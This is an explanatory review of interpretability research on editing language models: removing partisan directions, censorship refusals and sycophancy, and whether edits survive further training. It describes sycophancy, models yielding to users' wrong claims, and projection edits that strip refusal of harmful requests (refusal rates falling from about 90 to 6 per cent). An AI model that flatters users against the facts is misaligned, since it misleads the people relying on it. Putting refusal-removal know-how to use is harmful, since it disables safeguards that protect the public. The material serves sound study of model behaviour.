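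### Balanced text over partisan activations

In a companion study, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared the same Instruct model with its base version, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. She gave both versions 84 sentence openings about politics, history, science and everyday matters. The base model often took a side, calling Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right. The Instruct model described the policy or listed arguments for and against.

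Scores along the partisan direction also narrowed, from a range of −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model to −0.011 to 0.388 in the Instruct model. Because the direction comes from the Instruct model, the base model's scores can't be read as a measure of its partisanship, but the narrowing along this shared axis is clear.

Tam next used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector into a small number of features. Five features matched political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or progressive campaigning. These features were active on some prompts in the base model but on none of the 84 prompts in the Instruct model.

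She then added feature directions to both models at layer 18. She tested five features and the full partisan direction, each at five strengths on 12 prompts, which gave 360 outputs per model. At the highest strength, the feature for attacks on Biden led the base model to call federal diversity programmes "a joke". With the same vector added, the Instruct model explained what the programmes are meant to do. The Instruct model's text is balanced in every printed comparison.

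Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut its causal connection to the output. She reports that steering moved both models' partisan scores equally, but adding a vector changes the score by the same amount in any model, so this follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence about representation. "Cut" also seems too strong, because in *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering the Instruct model along the full partisan direction did change its stance. The connection may be weak for single features and strong for the full direction, or the steering strengths may not have been comparable.

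The two studies also report different results for Medicare for All. The Instruct model described the policy plainly when nothing had been removed, but gave a conservative argument after the partisan direction was removed. In the replies printed in the removal study, the model continued the prompt's unfinished sentence, whereas in those printed in the companion study it began a new answer, as it would in a chat. If the prompts were given to the model in different formats, the chat format may have contributed more to neutrality than removing the direction did.

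### Refusals removed and facts lost

Neutral-sounding text can also be false. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied political censorship in open models, many of them from China. Frank computed a "sensitivity direction" as the difference in means between 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. He then removed this direction from one layer at a time while the model ran.

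Qwen3-8B stopped refusing questions about Tiananmen, but it then gave wrong facts. In one reply, it replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Of 96 replies, 39 per cent described the wrong event, 20 per cent gave a wrong date, 19 per cent were garbled, 14 per cent lost the topic and only 1 per cent were accurate. Frank's text gives a combined figure of 72 per cent for wrong events and wrong dates, but his table gives 59 per cent. The higher figure fits only if it includes the replies that lost the topic.

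He infers that this model stores knowledge of the event together with the signal to censor it. But the removal strengths ran from 2 to 20, all of which reverse the component instead of removing it. Most refusals remained at 2 and were gone at 8, where the reversed component is seven times its original size. The model may therefore have had the facts and described wrong events only because it was pushed strongly in the reverse direction. Pushing along the direction for refusing harmful requests produced no wrong events in 48 replies, so large pushes don't always have this effect.

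For comparison, Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction, at six layers each. On Qwen3-8B, none of these 18 controls changed the refusal rate by more than 2.8 percentage points from its starting value of 23.6 per cent. These results can't be compared directly with the end of all refusals about Tiananmen, because the prompts were different. On the 72 prompts used for the controls, removing a sensitivity direction computed from eight topics lowered the refusal rate only to about 18.4 per cent, a drop of about 5 points. The controls are even less informative for the other models, which seldom refused to begin with. DeepSeek-R1, for example, initially refused two of 48 prompts (4.2 per cent).

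Three other models, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, did not lose factual accuracy. Accurate answers rose from 46.9 to 53.1 per cent and evasive ones fell from 18.8 to 12.5 per cent. With 32 replies in each condition, each change amounts to only two replies, which is weak evidence that removal substantially reduced censorship. The results are still good evidence that it did little damage in these models.

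Frank also found that a model can stop refusing without becoming more neutral. Qwen3-8B refused 25 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese about sensitive subjects. Two later Qwen3.5 models refused none of the 16 prompts, which an audit that counted only refusals would have recorded as an improvement, but an automated judge gave their answers the maximum score for following the party's line.

### Declaring a user neutral

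The clearest measurements of the effect of a neutrality statement come from non-political research in which a language model plays a person with given traits, so that researchers can study how one trait affects the person's choices. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait affects choices it shouldn't affect. One prompt describes a user who likes risk, and another describes a user who avoids it. Both users then choose between a bright orange and a grey phone case.

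The researchers compared three versions of the prompt. One left the user's taste in colour unstated, one gave a definite preference, and one described the user as having no consistent leaning. Neutrality required only that the split between the two cases stay the same when the attitude to risk changed, even if the split was uneven. A shift of more than 15 percentage points counted as a failure.

The tests covered five open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters and 477 invented decision settings. A stated preference reduced failures to between 0 and 3.6 per cent of settings, depending on the model, but 37.7 to 76.3 per cent still failed with a declaration of neutrality. When choices shifted both with and without the declaration, they shifted the same way in 1,237 of 1,240 cases. The declaration therefore seems to have left the original association between risk and colour in place.

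In 515 of 800 tests on a separate set of questions, a model correctly reported the user's declared neutrality at least 90 per cent of the time but still failed on the choice, so the failures were not due to missing the declaration. For the same reason, asking an edited model whether it is neutral would be a poor test of whether it chooses neutrally.

Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the step where the model compares the options and attends to the description of the user's attitude to risk. Blocking this attention reduced the unwanted shifts by 72 to 88 per cent, but also removed information the model needed for questions that were actually about risk. With every relevant attention head blocked, only 3 per cent of the proper effect of risk preference remained.

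Unlike "no leaning", a stated preference gives the model something that outweighs the influence of risk. When the researchers copied the content that attention reads from a stated preference into the neutral prompt, the unwanted shifts fell by 87 to 99 per cent. If political requests work similarly, "take no side" should be weaker than "give one paragraph to each side", because only the latter tells the model what to write. That would fit the success of the two-sided recipe in Stray and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has compared the two requests on an edited model.

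Ren and colleagues also erased a small set of directions from late layers, on prompts without a declaration of neutrality. This removed 56 to 86 per cent of the unwanted shift when models gave ratings on a seven-point scale, but only 13 to 31 per cent when they chose between two options.

### Why a stance might leak

Four explanations could account for a political stance that persists after both a weight edit and a request for neutrality. They can all be true at once.

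Parts of the model that the edit leaves unchanged may also carry the stance, and this explanation has the most direct support. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained left- and right-leaning copies of four models on six topics and looked for neurons whose activity differed between the copies. About 4.35 per cent of neurons differed on every topic, and about 0.65 per cent were specific to single topics. When the team copied the general neurons' activity from a right-leaning model into the original, the original moved to the right on all topics. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activity moved it mainly on the topic concerned. An edit that removes a general partisan direction could therefore leave a model's stance on immigration largely intact. However, the neurons were identified by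 comparing models after political training, and the original models may rely on them less.

Balance may itself be a trained position. Tam's comparison of the base and Instruct models supports this, since the habit of listing arguments for and against appeared only after further training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with their training data. It also argues that true neutrality is impossible, because giving equal room to every opinion would mean including defences of Nazism. Someone has to decide which views belong in a balanced answer, and the model learns that decision. There is therefore no reason to expect a model to become balanced just because an edit removes a stance. This explanation is less useful for predicting which stance will leak, but it suggests that an edit might damage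 the habit of balance along with the stance.

Removal may weaken a leaning without centring it. Partial removal of a leaning to the left leaves a weaker leaning to the left. Full removal sets the model's position along the partisan direction to zero, but balanced text does not lie at zero. In *The Neutral Mask*, Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 along this direction and Republican tweets 0.080, so zero is about halfway between the parties. But the Instruct model's activations before its balanced answers averaged 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet. Tam attributes most of this offset to the average position of the tweets she used to build the features, and some to a formal style more common among Republicans. Full removal would therefore move an already balanced model 0.169 towards the Democratic side.

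A researcher could aim for the value that goes with balanced text, c, in place of zero:

h' = h − d(d·h − c)

With c = 0.169, a vector that scores 0.3 moves to 0.169, and one that already scores 0.169 doesn't move. In a weight edit, the projection would go into the matrices and the constant cd into a bias term. Centred removal, described earlier, solves a different problem by changing the direction. Dang and Ngo point out that a direction that overlaps with what all text shares separates the two classes less well, so removing it also has too little effect on its target.

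*Value Entanglement* (2026) also found that fully removing a direction for a kind of value, such as moral goodness, had no reliable effect. The study therefore doubled the strength of the removal, which reverses the component along that direction. Doing this to a political leaning risks replacing one side with the other.

Naming a topic may activate a model's political stance. In Tam's base model, an opening that named the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, scored 1.253, and one that named the American Civil Liberties Union scored −0.5. The model completed each in the named organisation's voice. The experiments on simulated users suggest how this could work, because the description of risk influenced the model's choice when it compared the options. But they don't suggest that a neutrality statement increases bias by mentioning the subject, since the average bias towards one kind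 of option was about the same with the statement as without it. The political features that Tam identified stayed inactive in the Instruct model even when prompts named abortion or Trump, so the idea that naming a topic activates a stance looks weaker for instruction-trained models than for base models.

### An experiment to tell them apart

A better test would vary both the edit and the request. It would give the same prompts, with and without the request, to an unedited model, a copy with the partisan direction removed from its weights, and a control copy with a random direction removed.

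| Model | No request | Neutrality request | Request for the stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Normal leaning | Normal effect of the request | Normal effect of the request |
| Partisan direction removed | Leakage | Leakage despite the request | Override |
| Random direction removed | Effect of any edit | Effect of any edit | Effect of any edit |

The neutrality column would need separate versions for giving no opinion, presenting both sides and describing without framing. Half of the topics should be ones where the unedited model leans left, and half ones where it leans right. Otherwise, an edit that shifts all answers to the right could be mistaken for one that produces neutrality.

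The log-odds account helps interpret the results. Suppose the unedited model leans left in 60 per cent of its replies without a neutrality request and in 20 per cent with one. The request divides the odds of a left-leaning reply by six. If the edited model leans left in 30 per cent of replies without a request, and the request still divides the odds by six, the rate with a request should be about 7 per cent. If the rate instead stayed near 30 per cent, that would mean the edit had made the model less responsive to requests for neutrality.

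The grid alone would show whether a stance leaks, but not why. Each explanation needs one further comparison.

| Explanation | Further comparison | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Other carriers | Remove more partisan directions, in every layer | The leaning shrinks with each direction removed |
| Balance is trained | Compare the effect of neutrality requests before and after the edit | The edit weakens the request, and a random edit doesn't |
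| Removal doesn't centre | Vary the removal strength and the target value c | The leaning disappears at a value other than zero |
| Naming activates the stance | Describe a policy with and without its usual name | The leaning appears mainly when the name does |

The column for stance requests helps separate the first two explanations. If other carriers of the stance remain, a request for a left-wing answer should bring back most of it. If the edit has removed the stance but damaged the model's tendency to give balanced answers, that request should fail, and answers to neutrality requests should become lopsided or incoherent.

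*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a judge place each reply on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing example, with 3 for a balanced reply. This scale would suit a test of neutrality requests better than the scoring by Zhang and colleagues, whose judge had to label every reply left or right and so could not record neutrality. But a reply that says nothing could also get a 3, so two separate scores should record whether the reply makes each side's case and whether its facts are right.

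The test should include both open-ended and forced-choice questions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) finds that the choice of test can exaggerate models' left-wing tendencies, and Tam notes that a model forced to agree or disagree cannot give a balanced answer. People should also check a sample of the scores. In Frank's study, an automated judge labelled 43 replies politically evasive, but the human rater agreed on only 14.

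The experiment would also need many more replies than the published examples provide. Each cell of the grid would need about 290 independent replies to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in slanted replies from 30 to 20 per cent. Most of those replies should come from different prompts, because repeated completions of one prompt tend to resemble each other.

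## Sycophancy and requests for objectivity

Users often reveal their opinions when they ask a question, and language models tend to shift their answers towards those opinions. Researchers call this sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that simply stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The obvious remedy is to ask the model to be objective.

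Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. To measure the movement, researchers need the same question with and without the opinion. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, use questions with two possible answers. Their score s is the log-odds of the answer the user favours against the other one, and they define the belief push as

Δ = s(with the opinion) − s(without it)

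If the opinion raises the probability of the user's answer from 0.27 to 0.73, the log-odds go from −1 to 1, so the push is 2. If the probability is 0.73 both with and without the opinion, the model usually gives the user's answer, but the push is 0. A negative push means the opinion makes the user's answer less likely.

### An instruction that increased the push

Hassani and colleagues tested three open mixture-of-experts models: OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Granite. In these models, an MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. They paired 8,234 questions containing an opinion with copies without the opinion, and kept 1,648 pairs for the final test. They changed activations only at the token where the model chooses its answer, and did not edit the weights.

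Instructing the models to answer objectively increased the belief push by 29 per cent on OLMoE, 8 per cent on Qwen and 24 per cent on Granite. The researchers conclude that the instruction made the models more sensitive to the user's opinion. However, a larger push does not necessarily change more answers. If an instruction made a model more decisive by scaling up every log-odds score by 29 per cent, the push would grow by the same proportion, but the model would choose the same answers. Counting changed answers would show whether the larger push had altered more of them, but the researchers report the effect of prompting only as a change in the push.

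They also tried subtracting a direction. They computed v, the mean difference in a component's output between prompts with and without the opinion. Both prompts in a pair already contained the same answer, so v should not reflect a difference between answers. They did this only for attention and expert components that seemed to cause the push, which they identified by swapping activations between the paired prompts. Constant subtraction then changes each component's output o to

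o' = o − cv

where c sets the strength. This removed 42 per cent of the push on OLMoE, 31 per cent on Qwen and 38 per cent on Granite. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell to 72, 65 and 75 per cent of its original level.

### Subtracting only what is present

Constant subtraction removes the same amount whether or not the output reflects the user's opinion. The researchers' alternative, conditional subtraction, applies the earlier projection formula along v with strength c, so the amount removed depends on how much of v the output contains. They also trained a gate, a small function that reads the activations and sets how much of a fixed vector to subtract. Training rewarded smaller subtractions and penalised changes to the model's answers when no opinion was present.

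Each table cell gives the figures for OLMoE, Qwen and Granite, in that order. Accuracy is a percentage of the unedited model's score. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Method | Push removed (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | 42, 31, 38 | 72, 65, 75 | 92, 93, 99 | 101, 98, 93 |
| Conditional subtraction | 77, 87, 60 | 100, 92, 103 | 86, 85, 80 | 102, 86, 66 |
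| Learned gate | 90, 63, 32 | 115, 111, 115 | 82, 85, 89 | 98, 96, 96 |

Conditional subtraction removed far more of the push on every model and largely preserved mathematics performance. The gate did best on OLMoE but removed less than constant subtraction on Granite. Both conditional methods reduced MMLU accuracy more than constant subtraction did on all three models. Hassani and colleagues suggest that GSM8K scores above 100 may be due to low starting scores or chance, and don't interpret them as better reasoning. The interventions act only when the model picks an answer, so the scores also don't measure the effect of keeping them on while the model works through a problem.

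Building conditional subtraction into the components' output matrices would make it a projection edit. It would then act at every token, including the tokens that state the user's opinion, so it might remove more of the push towards agreement but also do more damage. Hassani and colleagues tested the instruction and the subtraction separately, so their results don't show whether the two would work together, or whether a request to agree would restore the push.

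### Does the wording explain the failure?

Hassani and colleagues describe their instruction both as a request to be objective and as a request to ignore the user's opinion. A model could treat these two requests differently, since an objective adviser might still give the user's view some weight. Studies that compare several wordings find that wording matters, but not in the same way for every model.

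In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged cases in which the user was one of the parties. The researchers told them not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know which party was the user. Qwen2.5-7B still favoured the user by more than 11 logits (a log-odds scale) on average under every instruction. GPT-4.1 became slightly less biased under most instructions, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.9 logits.

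*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compares two system prompts. The gentle one asks the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. The longer, firmer one tells it to put truth above the user's approval and not to change its answer merely because the user objects. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model abandoned a correct answer under user pressure.

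| What the user does | Llama-3.1-8B: no prompt | Gentle | Firm | Qwen2.5-7B: no prompt | Gentle | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a wrong answer or doubts the right one | 57.4 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
| Hopes for a wrong answer | 57.7 | 4.3 | 19.0 | 73.6 | 41.8 | 35.0 |
| Objects after the model has answered | 84.7 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Gives a reason for a wrong answer | 89.7 | 79.2 | 89.5 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 75.0 |

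The gentle prompt worked far better than the firm one on Llama, but on Qwen the firm prompt worked better against two of the four kinds of pressure. Neither prompt helped much when the user gave a reason. The worst result was an increase of 2.9 points, so an instruction that backfires on every model, as in the experiment by Hassani and colleagues, looks unusual. Poor wording could explain their result, but so could using older mixture-of-experts models or measuring log-odds instead of changed answers.

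The gentle prompt that succeeded on Llama also reduced the model's accuracy on two tests that do not include a user's opinion, from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent on MMLU and from 62.4 to 37.2 per cent on a set of trivia questions. The model's resistance to the user may therefore partly reflect a general disruption of how it answers questions.

### Setting 1,000 weights to zero

Shapira and colleagues also suppressed sycophancy with a weight edit. For each model, they collected 512 conversations in which it gave in to a wrong suggestion or to unfounded doubt. They then estimated how setting a weight w to zero would change the loss ℓ, a number that rises as the model finds a given reply less likely:

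change in ℓ ≈ −w·(∂ℓ/∂w)

The fraction ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. If w is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.1 and make the sycophantic reply slightly less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for 512 ordinary replies. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 that ranked highest for sycophancy to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

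When the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one, the edited Llama gave in to the user on 37.5 per cent of questions, compared with 57.4 per cent for the unedited model. For Qwen, the edit lowered the rate from 51.3 to 29.4 per cent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed neither model's rate by more than half a percentage point. The edit reduced general accuracy far less than the gentle prompt did. Llama's MMLU score stayed about the same, while Qwen's fell from 67.9 to 64.3 per cent.

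Some of the researchers' prompts come close to ordering the edited models to be sycophantic, though none does so outright. In one set, the user says that a particular wrong answer would please them or asks the model to let it be the answer. The edited Llama and Qwen models still gave in on 38.7 and 36.0 per cent of questions respectively. When the user gave a reason and asked the model to reconsider, they gave in on 55.4 and 45.5 per cent. The edit made these appeals considerably less effective, but many still worked.

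After the edit, the models were also about as likely as before to flatter users by praising their poems, arguments or mathematics, or by validating their views of personal problems.

### When the correction is right

A model that yields less to its user may have become better at judging claims, or just less likely to change its answers. To find out which, Shapira and colleagues kept the same 1,000 weights at zero and attributed claims to sources described as reliable, such as a professor, a textbook or a factual tool. They had not used such claims to choose the weights. They also included questions that the model had first answered incorrectly, with the user or the source then giving the right answer.

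The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama: original | Edited | Qwen: original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Right answer from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

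The edit was meant to block users' mistakes, but on Llama it weakened useful corrections more. It reduced the effect of a user's wrong answer by 35 per cent and the effect of a right answer from a reliable source by 53 per cent. The results were better on Qwen, where the reductions were 42 and 25 per cent respectively. A smaller shift in log-odds doesn't always change the final answer, but the researchers also found fewer changed answers in nearly every condition, including those where a change would have been an improvement.

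They then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 30.2 per cent on Qwen and 38.8 per cent on Llama were also in the sycophancy set. Two random selections of this size from billions of weights would share almost none. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples reproduced only 69.9 per cent of the weights on Qwen and 84.7 per cent on Llama, so the overlap is nearly half of what the method could be expected to find. Weights selected for recalling trivia overlapped with the sycophancy set by 1 per cent or less.

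That comparison rules out general factual recall, but the trivia questions were open-ended and contained no claims, so some of the shared weights might handle any sentence that singles out an option in a multiple-choice question. Multiple-choice prompts that mention an option without endorsing or doubting it would test this.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is partly a failure of the useful process by which models revise their answers in light of new information. They report that four frontier models gave in to a false claim about equally often whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that the models weren't just seeking approval. But *When Truth Is Overridden* found that a user's claimed level of expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points. If models treated the user's opinion as evidence, an expert's opinion should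 have counted for more.

### The cost of resisting the user

An edit can therefore protect a model from a mistaken user by making it less responsive to claims in its context. The same change is a drawback when the user has spotted a real error, or when a retrieved document corrects something the model learned in training. Llama and Qwen could still use some information in the context after the edit. They inferred the meanings of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt about as well as before, though each test had only 100 questions.

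The same trade-off appears without weight edits. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion in 21 per cent of cases when it came from the user and 27 per cent when it came from a more credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 per cent. System prompts against sycophancy also made models follow reliable sources less, even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

A test that aims for a belief push of zero counts every response to the user's view as a fault, so it will miss this drawback. That may be reasonable for matters of opinion, but on questions of fact the user sometimes knows better. An evaluation should therefore include questions that the model gets wrong at first and report how often the model accepts a valid correction. The same check is needed for the edit in Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, which reduced sycophancy in 10 of 11 open models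 by weakening the dominant direction of a single MLP matrix.

The trade-off may be avoidable. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers activations with vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, although these vectors were not designed to reduce sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes this kind of steering as achieving 68 to 98 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy from a purpose-built vector while preserving accuracy when the user is right. But the model might have answered correctly in those cases without the user's help, so this is weaker evidence than a test in which the user corrects the model's mistakes.

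### Weight arithmetic

A different kind of weight edit uses two short rounds of further training. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a post by the researchers who developed the method, describes how they instruct a model to show a trait such as sycophancy and collect its replies, then do the same for the opposite trait. They train one copy of the model on each set, leaving out the instructions. If θ stands for the original weights and θ⁺ and θ⁻ for the weights of the two copies, the difference between what the copies learned is

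u = (θ⁺ − θ) − (θ⁻ − θ) = θ⁺ − θ⁻

Whatever both copies learned, such as the usual reply length, largely cancels out. Subtracting a multiple of u from the original weights should then suppress the trait. This is like a difference in means, but it uses weights instead of activations and can change many matrices at once.

The researchers compared weight arithmetic with activation steering on tests of sycophancy that differed considerably from the training examples. They found activation steering surprisingly weak and weight arithmetic more effective, especially at changing the content of an answer and not only its tone. They also trained a model on simple problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it on problems in which the user was always wrong. Weight arithmetic again did better at stopping the model from following the user. Because the user was never right,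 this test couldn't show whether the model had also become less likely to accept useful corrections.

The researchers describe their experiments as relatively crude. They tested one form of activation steering and checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. A commenter on the post reports an informal replication on a different trait, deference to authority, in which weight arithmetic scored slightly better than a carefully written prompt but worse than eight methods that change activations.

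The post reports no test in which a prompt asks the edited model for the suppressed trait. Such a test is more important because the copies are trained without the instructions, so they learn to show the trait without being asked. Subtracting what they learned might suppress spontaneous sycophancy but leave the model able to be sycophantic when told to. Li and colleagues, by contrast, kept the instruction in place while training their model to resist it.

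### When the prompt asks for sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, measured how much of the effect of such an instruction acts through a single direction. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the same 64 questions twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be. Each question had an existing sycophantic answer and a normal one, and they measured the model's preference by comparing the two answers' average log-probability per token. The preference for the sycophantic answer was 0.251 under the first instruction and −0.146 under the second, a difference of 0.397.

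They then took the model's layer 20 activations as it processed the answers under the sycophantic instruction, and replaced the component along the sycophancy direction with its value under the opposite instruction. This removed 29.7 per cent of the difference and left a preference of about 0.133, so the model still favoured the sycophantic answer. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5 per cent, and replacing the whole vector removed 80.8 per cent. Later layers could still attend to the instruction in the prompt, which may explain why replacing the whole vector did not remove all of its effect.

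Larger shifts along a direction counteracted more of the instruction. In replies to 300 questions, the researchers shifted the component by twice the gap between the two instructions. Doing this at layer 20 while the model wrote its reply closed 21.0 per cent of the difference in judged sycophancy. Using another direction at layer 15 throughout the prompt closed 54.5 per cent, and combining the two interventions closed 74.9 per cent.

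A projection edit would set the component to zero in every layer, so these figures don't predict its effect exactly. But most of the instruction's effect at layer 20 didn't depend on the chosen direction, and an edit that removes only that direction would not block the rest. Refusal behaved differently in the same model. After the researchers disrupted the computation behind it, restoring a single component brought back 94.2 per cent of the lost refusal signal. The two tests differ in design, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that an edit will suppress requested sycophancy as well as similar edits suppress refusal.

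## Suppressed behaviours after further training

In all the tests described so far, the weights stayed fixed after the edit. But people who download an open model often train it further, which changes the weights, including the edited ones. Reactivation is the return of a suppressed behaviour after such training.

Training can do things that a prompt can't. As shown earlier, full removal of a direction d makes dᵀW' = 0, so no input z can make an edited matrix write along d. Further training adds an update U to the matrix, which then writes

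d·((W' + U)z) = dᵀUz

along d. This is generally not zero, so training can restore a component that no wording of the prompt could restore. Training also changes matrices that the edit never touched, such as the ones through which later layers read the stream. Those layers can learn to produce the behaviour from another direction while d stays at zero.

A suppressed behaviour may return because training has reversed the edit, strengthened a mechanism that the edit left intact, or created a new one. A prompt can only activate mechanisms that already exist, so a behaviour that no prompt could elicit might still return after a little training.

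### Edited models after ordinary training

Glass and colleagues edited five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained them on ordinary data that nobody had chosen to undo the edits. One edit, a projection edit, suppresses refusal. The other makes replies shorter. The researchers computed its direction from prompts with and without a request for a brief answer, then increased what each matrix writes along it:

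W' = W + a·d(dᵀW)

With a = 0.5, the edit raises a matrix's output along d from 2 units to 3 but leaves an output of zero unchanged. It can therefore strengthen a tendency towards brevity but can't create one.

The researchers trained copies of each edited model in two ways. Supervised training used 262,144 example answers to instructions from OpenOrca, a public collection. The researchers estimate that about 0.1 per cent of these answers, or roughly 260, are refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own replies, another model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more probable. Because the scoring model gives harmful replies lower scores, this training also favours refusal, but it provides no example refusals to copy.

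The preservation score is the share of an edit's effect on behaviour that remains after further training. If B is the rate of the behaviour before the edit, E the rate after it and T the rate after further training,

preservation score = (B − T) / (B − E)

A preservation score of 1 means the edit's whole effect remains, and 0 means the behaviour is back at its original rate. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, refused 97 of 100 harmful requests before the edit, 8 after it and 63 after supervised training. Its score is (0.97 − 0.63)/(0.97 − 0.08) = 0.38, so a little over a third of the edit's effect remains. The table gives refusal rates for all five models, with preservation scores in brackets.

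| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 (0.38) | 0.08 (1.00) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 (0.47) | 0.01 (1.00) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 (0.56) | 0.03 (1.01) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.14 (0.98) |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 (−0.04) | 0.10 (0.89) |
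| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 (0.31) | 0.07 (0.98) |

On average, the edit lost more than two thirds of its effect under supervised training and almost none under reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better in general, because the two kinds of training used different data, and reinforcement learning took fewer than half as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate. Glass and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the two results.

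To check whether supervised training raises refusal rates even in models that were never edited, the researchers gave the unedited models the same training. The models' average refusal rate rose only from 0.90 to 0.94, but SOLAR's rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The edited SOLAR finished at 0.62, still below the 0.79 of the unedited copy. Its score of −0.04 suggests that nothing remains of the edit, but the score is 0.23 if the starting rate is taken as 0.79 instead of 0.60.

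The researchers also repeated one run five times to see how much the results vary by chance. The refusal rates ranged only from 0.13 to 0.16. However, this was a reinforcement-learning run, in which training hardly changed the rate. Supervised runs changed it a great deal and may vary more.

### Brevity with an instruction to be brief

Glass and colleagues measured brevity with 300 prompts that normally draw long answers, such as a request to explain the stock market. They added an instruction to give a very brief summary to every prompt. The average reply was 107.8 tokens before the edit and 60.7 after it. It was 68.6 tokens after supervised training, with an average preservation score of 0.73, and 59.4 tokens after reinforcement learning, with an average score of 1.03.

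In this test, the edit and the instruction both favoured short replies. The figures therefore measure how strongly the edited models respond to a request for brevity, not whether their replies are short without one. They also don't show whether a request for a long answer would override the edit, which the researchers could have tested by changing one sentence in each prompt.

Scores averaged 0.73 but varied widely between models. The three Llama models kept the whole effect of the edit through supervised training, with scores from 1.00 to 1.22, while Qwen scored 0.29 and SOLAR −0.03. Qwen's score was low partly because the edit had shortened its replies by only 14 tokens, so lengthening them by 10 in training reversed most of the effect. Training lengthened SOLAR's replies from 72 tokens to 128, slightly longer than before the edit.

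Glass and colleagues conclude that the more the training data oppose an edit, the more the edit loses its effect. OpenOrca contains refusals, which oppose the refusal edit, but few examples that directly oppose brevity. This explanation fits the averages, but it doesn't explain why SOLAR lost its brevity completely. The researchers also compared two different behaviours, and varying the number of refusals in the data would have been a more direct test.

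After reinforcement learning, unedited models' replies were 95.9 tokens long, so the edit accounts for most of the brevity there. The researchers also don't report the equivalent figure for supervised training, during which the edited Llama-3.1-8B's replies shortened from 85 to 70 tokens. If training on OpenOrca makes models' replies shorter, some of the preserved brevity came from the training rather than the edit.

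### How much of the edit came back

Refusals could have returned because training simply undid the edit. The recovery ratio measures this in the weights. For each matrix, dᵀW is a row of numbers, one for each input channel, that gives how strongly the channel makes the matrix write along d. Using B, E and T as before for the weights before the edit, after it and after further training,

recovery ratio = (‖dᵀW_T‖ − ‖dᵀW_E‖) / (‖dᵀW_B‖ − ‖dᵀW_E‖)

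It is 0 if the row is as short as the edit left it and 1 if the row has regained its original length. (For the brevity edit, which lengthens the row, 1 means that it has shrunk back.)

Across all 20 runs, training reversed an average of about 0.4 per cent of the weight edit, and no run reached 2 per cent. In the supervised runs on refusal, training removed 69 per cent of the edit's effect on behaviour but only about 1 per cent of the edit itself.

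Even these figures may overstate how much of the edit training undid, because the ratio compares lengths and ignores the pattern of the row. Suppose the original row was (3, 4), with length 5, and full removal set it to (0, 0). If training then adds (0.4, −0.3), the row has length 0.5 and the recovery ratio is 0.1. But the new row is perpendicular to the old one, so the matrix now writes along d in response to a different combination of inputs. The researchers therefore also calculated a stricter figure. With C for the change that the edit made to the weights and U for the change that training made, the share of the edit that training cancelled is

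−(U·C) / (C·C)

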